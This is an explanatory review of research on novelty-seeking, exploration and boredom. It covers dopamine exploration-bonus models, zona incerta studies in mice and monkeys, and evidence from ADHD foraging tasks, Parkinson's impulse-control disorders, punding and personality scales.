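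Some mice kept up the habit even when their surroundings were no longer boring. Seven of 32 began to poke more than 2.4 times a minute, six of them first in a session in the empty chamber, and they then also poked more in the chamber with toys. None of 16 mice given naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, reached this rate. The researchers report a p-value of 0.043 for that comparison, but an exact test of the same counts gives about 0.08, so a larger sample is needed.

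*Seeking motivation and reward*, a review of dopamine and motivation, counts anything that prompts and reinforces approach as a reward, so a puff of air can be a reward in an empty room and a punishment elsewhere. This does not explain why an empty room changes what the animal approaches.

### A bonus in the reward or in the starting value

In the standard account, brief bursts of firing by dopamine neurons report an error in the animal's prediction of reward. Leaving out discounting, the error is

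δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, and V(s) and V(s′) are the learned values of the previous state and the new one. When a monkey is learning that a sound precedes juice, its dopamine neurons at first respond to the juice. Later they respond to the sound, and their firing dips if the juice fails to arrive. But they also respond to new stimuli that have never come before a reward.

Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, proposed that these extra responses are exploration bonuses, and described two ways to build them in. One adds a novelty term n to the reward:

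δ = r + n + V(s′) − V(s)

The other adds a term φ, high for states with new stimuli, to the value of each state:

δ = r + V(s′) + φ(s′) − V(s) − φ(s)

Suppose a new tone plays and no juice follows, so that r and the learned values are 0. If the animal gets a novelty reward of 1 at the start of the tone, the error is +1 when the tone begins and 0 when it ends. If φ is instead 1 during the tone and 0 in silence, the error is +1 at the start and −1 at the end. These two errors cancel, so the animal gains nothing overall from hearing the tone, although the initial burst may still draw its attention.

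A fixed φ is equivalent to giving new states an optimistic starting value and letting experience correct it. It encourages exploration without changing which policy is best in the long run. A novelty reward can change the best policy, because the animal then gains from novelty itself. This difference bears on the old question of whether exploration is a basic drive or derived from other drives. If a rat opens an unknown door only because it overestimates the food behind it, its exploration is derived from its desire for food.

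The two versions also predict different firing patterns. An optimistic starting value produces a burst followed by a dip from the first trial, whereas a novelty reward produces only a burst at first. A dip can then develop with learning if the reward lasts for more than one moment. Kakade and Dayan cite a dopamine neuron in a cat that responded to a new tone with a burst and then a dip. This recording doesn't distinguish the two versions, because it was unclear how the pattern developed over the first few trials.

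### What recordings and drugs show about dopamine

Later recordings suggest that the dopamine response to novelty depends on where and when researchers measure it. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) compared dopamine responses in two parts of the mouse striatum. In the tail, at the rear, dopamine responded strongly to new cues. The ventral striatum, the part most closely linked to reward, showed no dopamine response to a cue until it had been paired with a reward. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single dopamine signal carries both novelty bonuses and reward prediction errors to the whole brain.

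*Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli* reports a different result for the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. New stimuli increased dopamine release there, even when nothing followed them, and also changed the response to familiar cues for unpleasant events. The two studies used different tasks, so they may not conflict, but novelty doesn't have one fixed effect on ventral dopamine. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* reports that timing also matters, since activity between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after a cue fits the reward-error account well, while faster changes may carry information about novelty.

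In 2014 Vincent Costa and colleagues tested whether changing dopamine affects choices. Monkeys chose among pictures that led to juice with different probabilities, and the researchers occasionally replaced a familiar picture with a new one. A drug that slows the removal of dopamine made the monkeys choose new pictures more often, but it did not change how fast they learned which pictures were most likely to lead to juice or how consistently they used that knowledge. In the model the researchers fitted to the choices, the drug raised the starting value of new pictures.

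This supports the optimistic version of Kakade and Dayan's proposal, as does a human imaging study, *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*. A model that gave new pictures higher starting values best described people's choices, and activity in the ventral striatum tracked this novelty bonus. But new pictures in such tasks might bring good rewards, so optimism about them is sensible. Such tasks can't show whether the animal or person would still want novelty after learning that it never brings a reward.

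Drugs also don't always have the effect that this account would suggest. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* found that people chose an unknown option more often when they had more choices left, as the value of information predicts. Drugs that reduce dopamine or noradrenaline function did not detectably change this. In cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, disrupting dopamine increased the effort they put into unfamiliar partners, according to the title of *Dopamine disruption increases cleanerfish cooperative investment in novel client partners*. These findings don't refute Costa's, because lowering dopamine in a person isn't simply the reverse of raising it in a monkey. But they make it risky to assume that more dopamine generally means more novelty-seeking.

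Another imaging study, *Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection*, seems to support the idea that novelty is a reward. The midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons was more active when a cue signalled a new picture than when it signalled a familiar one. Cues for food or money have a similar effect, and if novelty is a reward, its value should pass back to the cue in the same way. However, a simple learner with optimistic starting values could show the same pattern, because each new picture would start with a high value that the cue would come to predict.

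### Monkeys that want to know sooner

Advance information about a reward makes a cleaner test than a new picture, because the experimenter can make sure the information is useless. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose between two coloured targets. Either choice led to a large or a small drink a few seconds later, with equal probability. After one target, a symbol showed which drink was coming, while after the other, the symbol was unrelated to the size of the drink. The monkeys came to choose the informative target nearly every time. Dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information.

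In 2015 Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in evaluating options, while monkeys gave up a little juice for a cue with advance information about their reward. Neurons there responded to both the size of the drink and the availability of information, but as a population they represented the two differently. This region therefore seems to keep the two kinds of value separate, whereas dopamine neurons seem to combine them.

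The review *To know or not to know* reports that monkeys and people want advance information more when they are more uncertain, and prefer to get it earlier. Both findings fit the idea that information is a reward in itself, which the review presents as one possible interpretation. A rival account is that people like to know early because they enjoy looking forward to something good. *The value of what's to come* tested this account with brain imaging. It linked the pleasure of anticipation to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and changes in expected pleasure to the dopamine regions of the midbrain.

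If the second account is right, a monkey wants the informative symbol because of the drink, and its curiosity comes from ordinary reward. But early news can also be bad, and a monkey that learns it will get the small drink has less to look forward to. The account therefore works only if good news adds more pleasure than bad news takes away. Uncertain punishments are a better test, because a monkey has no reason to look forward to an air puff.

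### The zona incerta

Recent experiments suggest that the *zona incerta*, a small region beneath the thalamus, controls the approach to new things without relying on the usual reward signals. In 2021 Mehran Ahmadlou and colleagues studied inhibitory neurons in its middle part in mice. These neurons receive signals from the prefrontal cortex and inhibit the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region involved in defensive behaviour. Silencing these neurons made mice investigate objects and other mice less. Activating them led to closer investigation, such as biting and grasping an object instead of only sniffing it. *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior* (Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues, 2024) found that another pathway, from the same part of the zona incerta to a midbrain region that controls movement, also promotes exploration in mice.

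Ogasawara and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, studied monkeys that could make a new object appear by looking at certain familiar objects. The new objects did not predict juice. Many neurons in the zona incerta became active before eye movements that would make a new object appear. Weak electrical stimulation of the region made these eye movements easier to trigger, and inactivating it reduced novelty-seeking.

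Juice-seeking in monkeys depends heavily on the lateral habenula, a small region that influences dopamine neurons. Ogasawara and colleagues found that its neurons, and many of the dopamine neurons they recorded, did not regulate the search for new objects. Predictions of novelty came largely from a part of the temporal cortex involved in recognising and remembering objects. This is the best evidence from brain recordings that novelty-seeking can operate separately from ordinary reward. It also limits Kakade and Dayan's proposal, since monkeys apparently don't need a dopamine bonus to seek new objects.

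The recordings alone do not show that a monkey with an inactive zona incerta would seek juice as keenly as before. That would require evidence that the same inactivation reduces novelty-seeking but not the pursuit of a familiar reward. This evidence matters because the region has many other functions. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* reports that stimulating its inhibitory neurons in rodents can cause binge-like eating, and that some of these neurons drive the pursuit of prey. The title of Hormigo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior*, suggests an even wider role. The zona incerta may therefore promote active investigation in general, with novelty as one of several triggers.

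Even a brain pathway dedicated to novelty would be basic only in Barto's sense, which is limited to the animal's lifetime. The pathway itself could have evolved because new objects often turned out to be useful.

### When new things are frightening

Novelty can also repel animals. In 2022 Korleki Akiti and colleagues placed an unfamiliar object in an arena and tracked how mice moved around it. The mice approached it cautiously at first, then some engaged closely with it while others kept avoiding it. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, where Menegas and colleagues had found strong responses to new cues, discouraged engagement. The size of the dopamine response predicted which mice would be more wary.

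Akiti's group explained this with a pessimistic starting value. In their model, a mouse at first predicts some threat from a new object, and this prediction falls as the mouse approaches and nothing bad happens. A cautious mouse starts with a higher prediction of threat or learns more slowly that the object is safe. The model therefore needs no separate drive to avoid novelty, but it does need a built-in assumption that unfamiliar things may be dangerous.

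A dopamine response to something new is hard to interpret because it may encourage approach in one part of the striatum and hold the animal back in another. An agent built with only the first effect would rush towards anything unfamiliar. *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking and investigation across species* (Monosov, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2022), a joint review by researchers who studied the zona incerta in mice and monkeys, covers both reactions. It describes seeking or avoiding new objects as dependent on context, even before an animal has learned what the objects are worth.

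### Scanning bored and curious people

Brain imaging in people can link activity to reported feelings, which animal recordings can't do. Curiosity activates some of the same regions as reward. Lau and colleagues scanned some of the participants in their experiments where people risked electric shocks to learn the secret of a magic trick. The striatum was more active when people accepted the gamble, whether for an answer or for food. This fits the idea that curiosity and hunger influence decisions through shared brain mechanisms, but the activity may instead reflect closer attention or preparation to act in both cases.

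To study boredom, James Danckert and Colleen Merrifield scanned people watching a tedious video of men hanging up laundry. They focused on the *default mode network*, a set of brain regions that tend to be active when people rest or let their minds wander. During the video, activity in this network moved in the opposite direction to activity in the insula, a fold of cortex that processes signals from the body and helps direct attention to important events. Yawata and colleagues cite other studies in which the insula and prefrontal cortex responded to boring conditions, as did two regions towards the back of the brain, the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex.

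These patterns do not identify a boredom circuit. Default-mode activity could reflect the mind-wandering that boredom leads to, and the insula also responds to pain, hunger and the heartbeat. A scan taken during a dull film cannot show whether the activity produces boredom, results from it, or accompanies an attempt to stay awake.

Intervening in the brain gives stronger evidence, because the experimenter changes the activity and sees whether the behaviour changes too. Yawata and colleagues studied the insula in mice because of the human scans. When they silenced it in 12 mice, poking for air puffs in the empty chamber fell to about the level seen with toys. Silencing part of the parietal cortex in five other mice had no such effect. The mice with a silenced insula also moved around less, but they poked less even per unit of distance travelled. Stimulating the insula with light pulses 40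 times a second increased poking in the empty chamber but not in the one with toys, and pulses 10 times a second had no effect.

So activity in the insula helps to cause the behaviour in mice, whereas the scans of people show only that it accompanies boredom. But the mouse experiment doesn't establish that the insula generates boredom. Fast rhythms there increased before a poke, as they would if they built up with boredom, but they were stronger in the chamber with toys than in the empty one. Yawata and colleagues suggest that a mouse surrounded by toys needs a stronger urge before it will seek a puff. If so, the rhythms may reflect the urge to act rather than how boring the surroundings are.

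## Clinical evidence

People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often drop one activity for another. Some people who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease start to gamble, wander or sort objects for hours. Both behaviours can look like exploration with no evident purpose. At least four different changes could produce them, and a description of the symptoms rarely shows which one is responsible.

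| Possible change | What it should look like in a choice task |
|---|---|
| Higher value on novelty | The person picks new options even when the information is useless, but still avoids options known to be bad |
| Noisier choice | The person picks everything more evenly, bad options included |
| Faster loss of interest | The person leaves a repeated activity early, even for something familiar |
| Weaker control | The person knows the better choice but acts too soon or fails to stop |

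### Leaving the berry bush early

In a study published in 2024, David Barack and colleagues had 457 American adults collect virtual berries. A bush gave fewer berries with every pick, and moving to a new one took 1 or 5 seconds (Hedrih, 2024, *Individuals with ADHD may be better at foraging*). Participants played four two-minute games and then filled in a short screening questionnaire, the Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale. The 206 who screened positive for ADHD (Newshub, 2024, *ADHD could have been evolutionary advantage for early humans*) left bushes sooner than the rest and collected more berries.

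The higher earnings depend on the game. In foraging theory, the best time to leave a bush is when its yield falls below the average for the whole environment, travel time included. Participants generally stayed too long, so anything that made a person leave sooner was likely to bring in more berries. In a game where most people left too early, the same habit would have lowered earnings.

A positive screen is also not a diagnosis. Smithsonian magazine's *ADHD Traits Might Have Helped Hunter-Gatherers Collect More Food While Foraging* notes that almost half of the sample screened positive, ten times the rate among adults in general. Participants earned at most $3. The psychiatrist Annie Swanepoel pointed out that the game offered plenty of berries, whereas many early humans faced scarcity. Barack called the findings "an initial data point".

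Leaving early doesn't show a taste for novelty either, since the next bush was the same as the last one except that it was full. It could reflect a faster loss of interest, but it could also reflect noisier choice. In Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, the chance that a forager leaves is

p(leave) = 1 / (1 + exp(c + B r))

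where r is the reward now on offer, B is how strongly the choice depends on it, and c is a constant. Leaving and staying are equally likely when r equals −c/B. Suppose a bush yields 10 berries on the first pick, 9 on the second and so on, and the forager decides before each pick whether to go.

| Forager | B | c | Yield at which the odds are even | Average number of picks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
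| Steady | 2 | −10 | 5 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Noisy | 0.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Steady but harder to please | 2 | −14 | 7 | 3.3 | 0.8 |

The noisy forager has the same standard as the steady one but leaves about two picks earlier, because it might leave at random at each decision. Its average departure is almost the same as that of the forager with the higher standard, but the two differ in how much their departures vary from bush to bush. Scholey and colleagues found that random choice was enough to explain this variation in two groups of healthy young adults and in eight rats. They did not study ADHD, but their model shows why an earlier average departure can't identify what is different about people with symptoms.

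### New pictures and bad trees

A task that mixes new options with known ones can separate the explanations better. In *A neurocomputational account of reward and novelty processing and effects of psychostimulants* (2018), Sethi, Voon and colleagues tested 30 adults with ADHD and 30 controls of similar age and IQ, once on a stimulant and once on a placebo. On each trial, participants chose among three pictures, each with a fixed chance of paying £1. On a quarter of trials, a picture that was either new or familiar from a practice session replaced one of the three. New and familiar pictures paid equally well on average.

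The fitted model gives new and familiar pictures different starting values, and the difference is called the novelty bonus. This is the optimistic version of Kakade and Dayan's proposal about dopamine.

| Measure | ADHD | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures chosen on first appearance | 16.8% | 12.3% |
| Familiar pictures chosen on first appearance | 15.3% | 14.0% |
| Novelty bonus | £0.054 | £0.024 |
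| Learning rate | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Total winnings | £86.3 | £91.8 |

Patients clearly chose new pictures more often, and they won less. The estimated novelty bonus was more than twice as large in patients, but it varied so much between individuals that the difference could easily be due to chance. The groups did not differ in how randomly they chose. The results therefore support the explanation that patients value novelty more over the explanation that they choose more randomly, though less firmly than the study's summary suggests.

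A fifth possibility is that patients kept choosing new pictures because of their lower learning rate, not because they liked novelty more. Suppose a new picture starts with a value of 0.57 for everyone and then goes unrewarded twice. With a learning rate of 0.54, its value falls to 0.26 and then 0.12. With a rate of 0.39, it falls only to 0.35 and then 0.21, so a slow learner keeps trying a bad new picture for longer. Slow learning can't explain the first choice of a new picture, but it may explain why patients who persisted with new pictures won less.

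Sethi and colleagues also report that reward and novelty measures explained up to 41 per cent of the variation in symptoms. They got this figure by fitting eight measures to 30 patients, so it is probably much too high.

*Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* (Dubois and Hauser, 2022) reports a much larger study, with 580 participants and main predictions registered in advance. Participants chose among three trees at a time, trying to pick large apples. They had already seen several apples from some trees and none from others, and some trees had produced a poor apple. Choosing an untried tree could reflect novelty-seeking, while choosing the poor tree suggests a person is ignoring what they know, which Dubois and Hauser call value-free random exploration.

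People with more ADHD symptoms made more random choices. The correlation was 0.157, so the two measures shared about 2.5 per cent of their variation. The correlation between ADHD symptoms and the novelty bonus was only 0.083 and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. An earlier study of young people, *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, also linked ADHD symptoms to random choice, with a correlation of 0.26.

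Participants could pick either one apple or six from a set of trees. Everyone chose the poor tree more often when they had six picks, but the link between ADHD symptoms and choosing that tree was about equally strong in both cases. If people with symptoms chose it to learn something for later, the link should have weakened when there was no later pick. Their choices may therefore not have been exploration. A lapse of attention or a hasty click would look the same, so although the task can distinguish novelty-seeking from random choice, it can't show whether random choices reflect weaker control.

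The two studies disagree about both novelty and noise. Both could be right about their own samples, since one tested patients from specialist clinics and the other tested members of the public, most of whom presumably had no diagnosis. The larger study deserves more weight for symptoms in the general population, and its results suggest careless or random choice. Research on children is ambiguous in the same way. *Lower Attentional Skills predict increased exploratory foraging patterns* (Van den Driessche, Chevrier and colleagues, 2019) reported that children with higher scores on an ADHD questionnaire made longer transitions between the items they found, whether they searched a display or their own memory. These children might have been trying to look somewhere different, or they might have lost their place.

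Stimulants bring some of these measures closer to normal. In Sethi's study, patients won £4.2 more on the drug than on the placebo, while controls won £4.2 less. The difference between the groups' changes was statistically clear, but neither change was clear by itself. The drug also reduced the patients' midbrain response to novelty. But these results are mostly evidence about the drug. The patients took stimulants regularly and had stopped for only three days, so withdrawal may have worsened their unmedicated performance. Stimulants act on noradrenaline as well as dopamine, and better attention could raise winnings without changing how much anyone values novelty.

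Patients who had taken stimulants for longer had smaller novelty bonuses. This could be a lasting benefit of treatment, but it could equally mean that people strongly drawn to new things are more likely to stop taking a daily medicine.

### Is it hypercuriosity?

The neuroscientist Anne-Laure Le Cunff has proposed that some traits of ADHD amount to *hypercuriosity*, an intense, hard-to-control urge to explore. The review *Beyond Comorbidity* summarises her evolutionary argument. Apes and monkeys in captivity are often more curious than wild ones, perhaps because they have free time and face little danger. Modern life is also structured and fairly safe, so it might amplify the same tendency in people with ADHD.

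*Hyperactive–impulsive ADHD traits predict higher curiosity in adults* (Le Cunff, Russell and Dommett, 2026) surveyed 521 adults in Britain, about half of whom reported a clinical diagnosis of ADHD. It measured curiosity with ten statements about seeking out new experiences and welcoming uncertainty. People with a diagnosis or a self-diagnosis scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the others. The correlation between curiosity and hyperactive-impulsive symptoms was 0.30. Inattention was also related to curiosity, but did not predict it independently of hyperactivity and impulsivity.

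The two questionnaires ask about some of the same things, but removing the overlapping items barely changed the result. Recruitment is a bigger problem. Le Cunff and colleagues advertised a study of ADHD and curiosity, partly through their own newsletter and social media, so people who think of their ADHD as a form of curiosity had a particular reason to take part. They think this self-selection is more likely to have affected the sample's average level of curiosity than the association between ADHD and curiosity within it. That seems optimistic, because an advertisement that appeals most to people with both traits would strengthen the association.

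The survey also cannot show that anyone explores more. A restless person may describe their frequent switching as curiosity when an observer would call it distraction. The proposal combines a strong response to new things with weak inhibition, so it covers two of the four possibilities. Dubois and Hauser found that hyperactive-impulsive symptoms were associated with choosing trees known to be bad, which is hard to call curiosity. Hypercuriosity is so far a reasonable description of how some people with ADHD see themselves. To support it as an explanation, researchers would need to show that those people give something up to get information that other people don't pursue.

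### Parkinson's disease and dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which makes movement slow and stiff. The main drugs replace or imitate the missing dopamine. Up to 14 or 15 per cent of patients who take them develop *impulse-control disorders* such as compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behaviour, according to *Nigrostriatal Dopaminergic Denervation Does Not Promote Impulsive Choice in the Rat*.

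In 2011 Atbin Djamshidian and colleagues gave patients the same kind of three-picture task that Sethi's group later used. Those with impulse-control disorders chose new pictures more often than the other patients did, whether or not they had just taken their medication. The review *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports that affected patients also often score higher on novelty-seeking questionnaires.

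However, affected patients' preference for new pictures looks more like an immediate attraction than a taste for information. *Risky decision-making and affective features of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* cites experiments in which these patients gathered less information than others before making a decision. They are also more inclined to take a small reward now instead of a larger one later, and *Trait Impulsivity and Anhedonia* notes that dopamine drugs strengthen this preference. People who give later rewards so little weight should have less reason to explore for future gain, just as the simulated rat rewarded only by food left the unknown door shut when it discounted the future steeply. But waiting days for money and waiting a few seconds for the next trial may involve different processes.

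There is little laboratory evidence for the alternative explanation that affected patients have weaker control. They mostly perform normally on tests where they must cancel a movement or ignore a misleading word. *Uncovering the neurophysiology of mood, motivation and behavioral symptoms in Parkinson's disease* reports that some groups of affected patients were less impulsive than other patients on such tests. But stopping a finger movement is a poor model of leaving a casino, so these tests don't rule out a failure of control over larger decisions.

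It is also unclear how much of the attraction to novelty comes from the drugs. Most treated patients never develop these disorders, and *Behavioral and Neuroanatomical Account of Impulsivity in Parkinson's Disease* describes recent evidence that the drugs interact with an existing vulnerability. Djamshidian's comparison of the same patients on and off medication suggests a lasting trait, but months of treatment may change the brain in ways that skipping a dose doesn't reverse. To find out whether the trait came before the treatment, researchers would have to test patients before their first prescription and follow them for years.

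### Sorting buttons for hours

*Punding* is prolonged, repetitive and purposeless activity, usually with objects. In the early 1970s, the Swedish psychiatrist Gösta Rylander took the word from the slang of amphetamine users. People with Parkinson's disease who pund may spend hours sorting buttons, lining up pebbles, or taking apart and reassembling a radio. They often neglect meals and sleep and get irritated when someone interrupts.

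Estimates of how common punding is in Parkinson's disease vary with the patients studied and the methods used. Andrew Evans and colleagues found it in 14 per cent of 123 patients in 2004, mostly those on high doses, while Janis Miyasaki and colleagues found it in 1.4 per cent of 291 patients in 2007.

People who pund keep repeating an activity after it has stopped teaching them anything, though the behavior can look like curiosity about how things work. They may learn something from dismantling their first radio, but not from dismantling the hundredth. A count bonus or a reward for learning progress would fade as they handled the same object repeatedly. The recency reward of the simulated bird would send them to whatever they had neglected longest, and boredom should also drive them away. Punding therefore doesn't fit any of these mechanisms, which would all lead a person to stop or switch.

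Noisier choice doesn't explain the repetition either, because random choices would break up a routine. Weaker control could explain why people don't stop, but not why they chose buttons. The drugs might instead interfere with the learning signal. Normally a prediction error shrinks to zero as an outcome becomes expected. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs add a burst of dopamine that the brain cannot learn to predict. If dopamine treatment did something similar, it would keep reinforcing whatever the patient was doing, however dull. That would explain the repetition, but it is only an analogy, since Redish's model was about drug-taking.

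Two other behaviours in the same group differ from punding. *Hobbyism* is excessive devotion to an ordinary interest, such as art or the internet, which can keep supplying new material. *Walkabouts* are bouts of purposeless wandering, which could take a person to new places or along a familiar route. If a clinician records only that a patient has one of these "impulsive-compulsive behaviours", the record omits whether the behaviour exposes the patient to anything new, which matters for theories of novelty. Researchers have also studied the compulsive side of these disorders less than the impulsive side.

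### Apathy and depression

Apathy and impulsiveness are not simple opposites, though both seem to occur in Parkinson's disease. If too much dopamine treatment makes people seek novelty, too little dopamine might make them stop exploring, and many patients do become apathetic or depressed. However, *Trait Impulsivity and Anhedonia* treats the loss of pleasure as a possible second route to impulse-control disorders, perhaps because people who enjoy little look for stronger stimulation.

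Recent experiments don't show the expected fall in exploration either. In *Suboptimality in foraging and its association with age and mental health factors*, people collected rewards from patches that gradually ran out. Most stayed too long, especially older people. People with more depressive symptoms overstayed less, and apathy was unrelated to foraging behavior. Earlier departure, which Barack's group linked to ADHD symptoms, is therefore also associated with depressive symptoms, so it can't be a specific sign of a tendency to explore.

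Dubois and Hauser found something similar in their apple-tree task. Participants who scored higher on a combined measure of depression and anxiety chose untried trees more often (a correlation of 0.19) and the best-known tree less often, but they did not choose more randomly. Dubois and Hauser had not predicted this. They tested members of the public online, and their measure mixes low mood with social and general anxiety, so the result is weak evidence about severe depression. People with low mood may see less to lose in giving up a familiar reward, but the study did not test this explanation.

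Apathy may also fail to show in the laboratory because the experimenter puts options on a screen and asks for a choice. An apathetic person may choose among them normally yet never look for any at home. Meagher and Mason solved a related problem with mink by measuring how readily the animals approached things when nobody made them. A comparable test for people would be to leave them alone in a room with various objects and record whether they touched any.

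### What the personality scales measure

In much of this literature, novelty-seeking means a score on a questionnaire that the psychiatrist Robert Cloninger introduced in the 1980s. The scale covers excitement about exploring, impulsiveness, extravagance with money, and disorderliness, and only the first is clearly about novelty. In Sethi's study, adults with ADHD averaged 22.9 and controls 17.6, a difference of about one standard deviation. Much of that difference could come from impulsiveness and disorderliness, which are close to symptoms of ADHD.

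The scale captures something about how people respond to new things. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the brain's response to the novelty bonus was larger in people with higher scores. But this correlation doesn't show which of the scale's four components is responsible.

Marvin Zuckerman's Sensation Seeking Scale measures the desire for varied, novel and intense experiences, and the willingness to take risks for them. It has separate parts for thrill and adventure, new experiences, disinhibition, and susceptibility to boredom. James Hittner and Rhonda Swickert combined 61 studies in 2006 and found an average correlation of 0.26 between sensation seeking and alcohol use, so the two share about 7 per cent of their variation. The correlation was highest for disinhibition, at 0.37, and lower for the other parts, including boredom. Some disinhibition items ask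 about drinking and wild parties, and this overlap produces part of the correlation with alcohol use.

In gambling, the traits most closely related to self-control seem to matter most. A 2011 meta-analysis of 44 studies by Vance MacLaren and colleagues found that pathological gamblers scored about one standard deviation higher than other people on acting rashly when upset, and 0.84 standard deviations higher on acting without forethought. A person can have either trait without liking novelty.

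The Boredom Proneness Scale, which Richard Farmer and Norman Sundberg published in 1986, has 28 items about how easily a person gets bored. Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues found in 1990 that 48 pathological gamblers scored higher on it than 40 controls. The gamblers may have gambled to escape boredom, but months of gambling could also make ordinary life seem dull. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a questionnaire that people fill in only once. The scale also includes items on how easily people concentrate, so someone with ADHD may score high because of poor attention, which Seiler and Dan list among the causes of boredom.

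Proneness to boredom is different from novelty-seeking. Seiler and Dan cite a study in which people who were more open to new experiences were more curious but less prone to boredom. If curiosity and proneness to boredom reflected a single drive, more open people should have scored higher on both.

Researchers once hoped that a gene would link these traits. In 1996 two groups reported that people with a longer version of DRD4, the gene for one type of dopamine receptor, scored higher on novelty-seeking. In 2018 Sethi and colleagues still cited DRD4 as common to novelty-seeking and ADHD. A 2009 meta-analysis by Ian Gizer and colleagues supported a modest link with ADHD, finding that the odds of a diagnosis were about 1.3 times as high for people with the long version. If 5 per cent of people without it had ADHD, about 6.4 per cent of people with it would.

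Later research has not confirmed the link with personality. In 2002, Avraham Kluger and two colleagues, one of whom had led an original study, combined 20 studies of nearly 4,000 people. The average difference in novelty-seeking was 0.06 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Marcus Munafò and colleagues reached the same conclusion about this version of the gene in 2008, and found only tentative signs that another variant in DRD4 might matter. In 2010, Karin Verweij and colleagues scanned the genomes of 5,117 people and found no common variant reliably associated with any of Cloninger's temperament scales. Such scans can miss repeated stretches of DNA like the one in DRD4, but the 20 earlier studies had measured that stretch directly.
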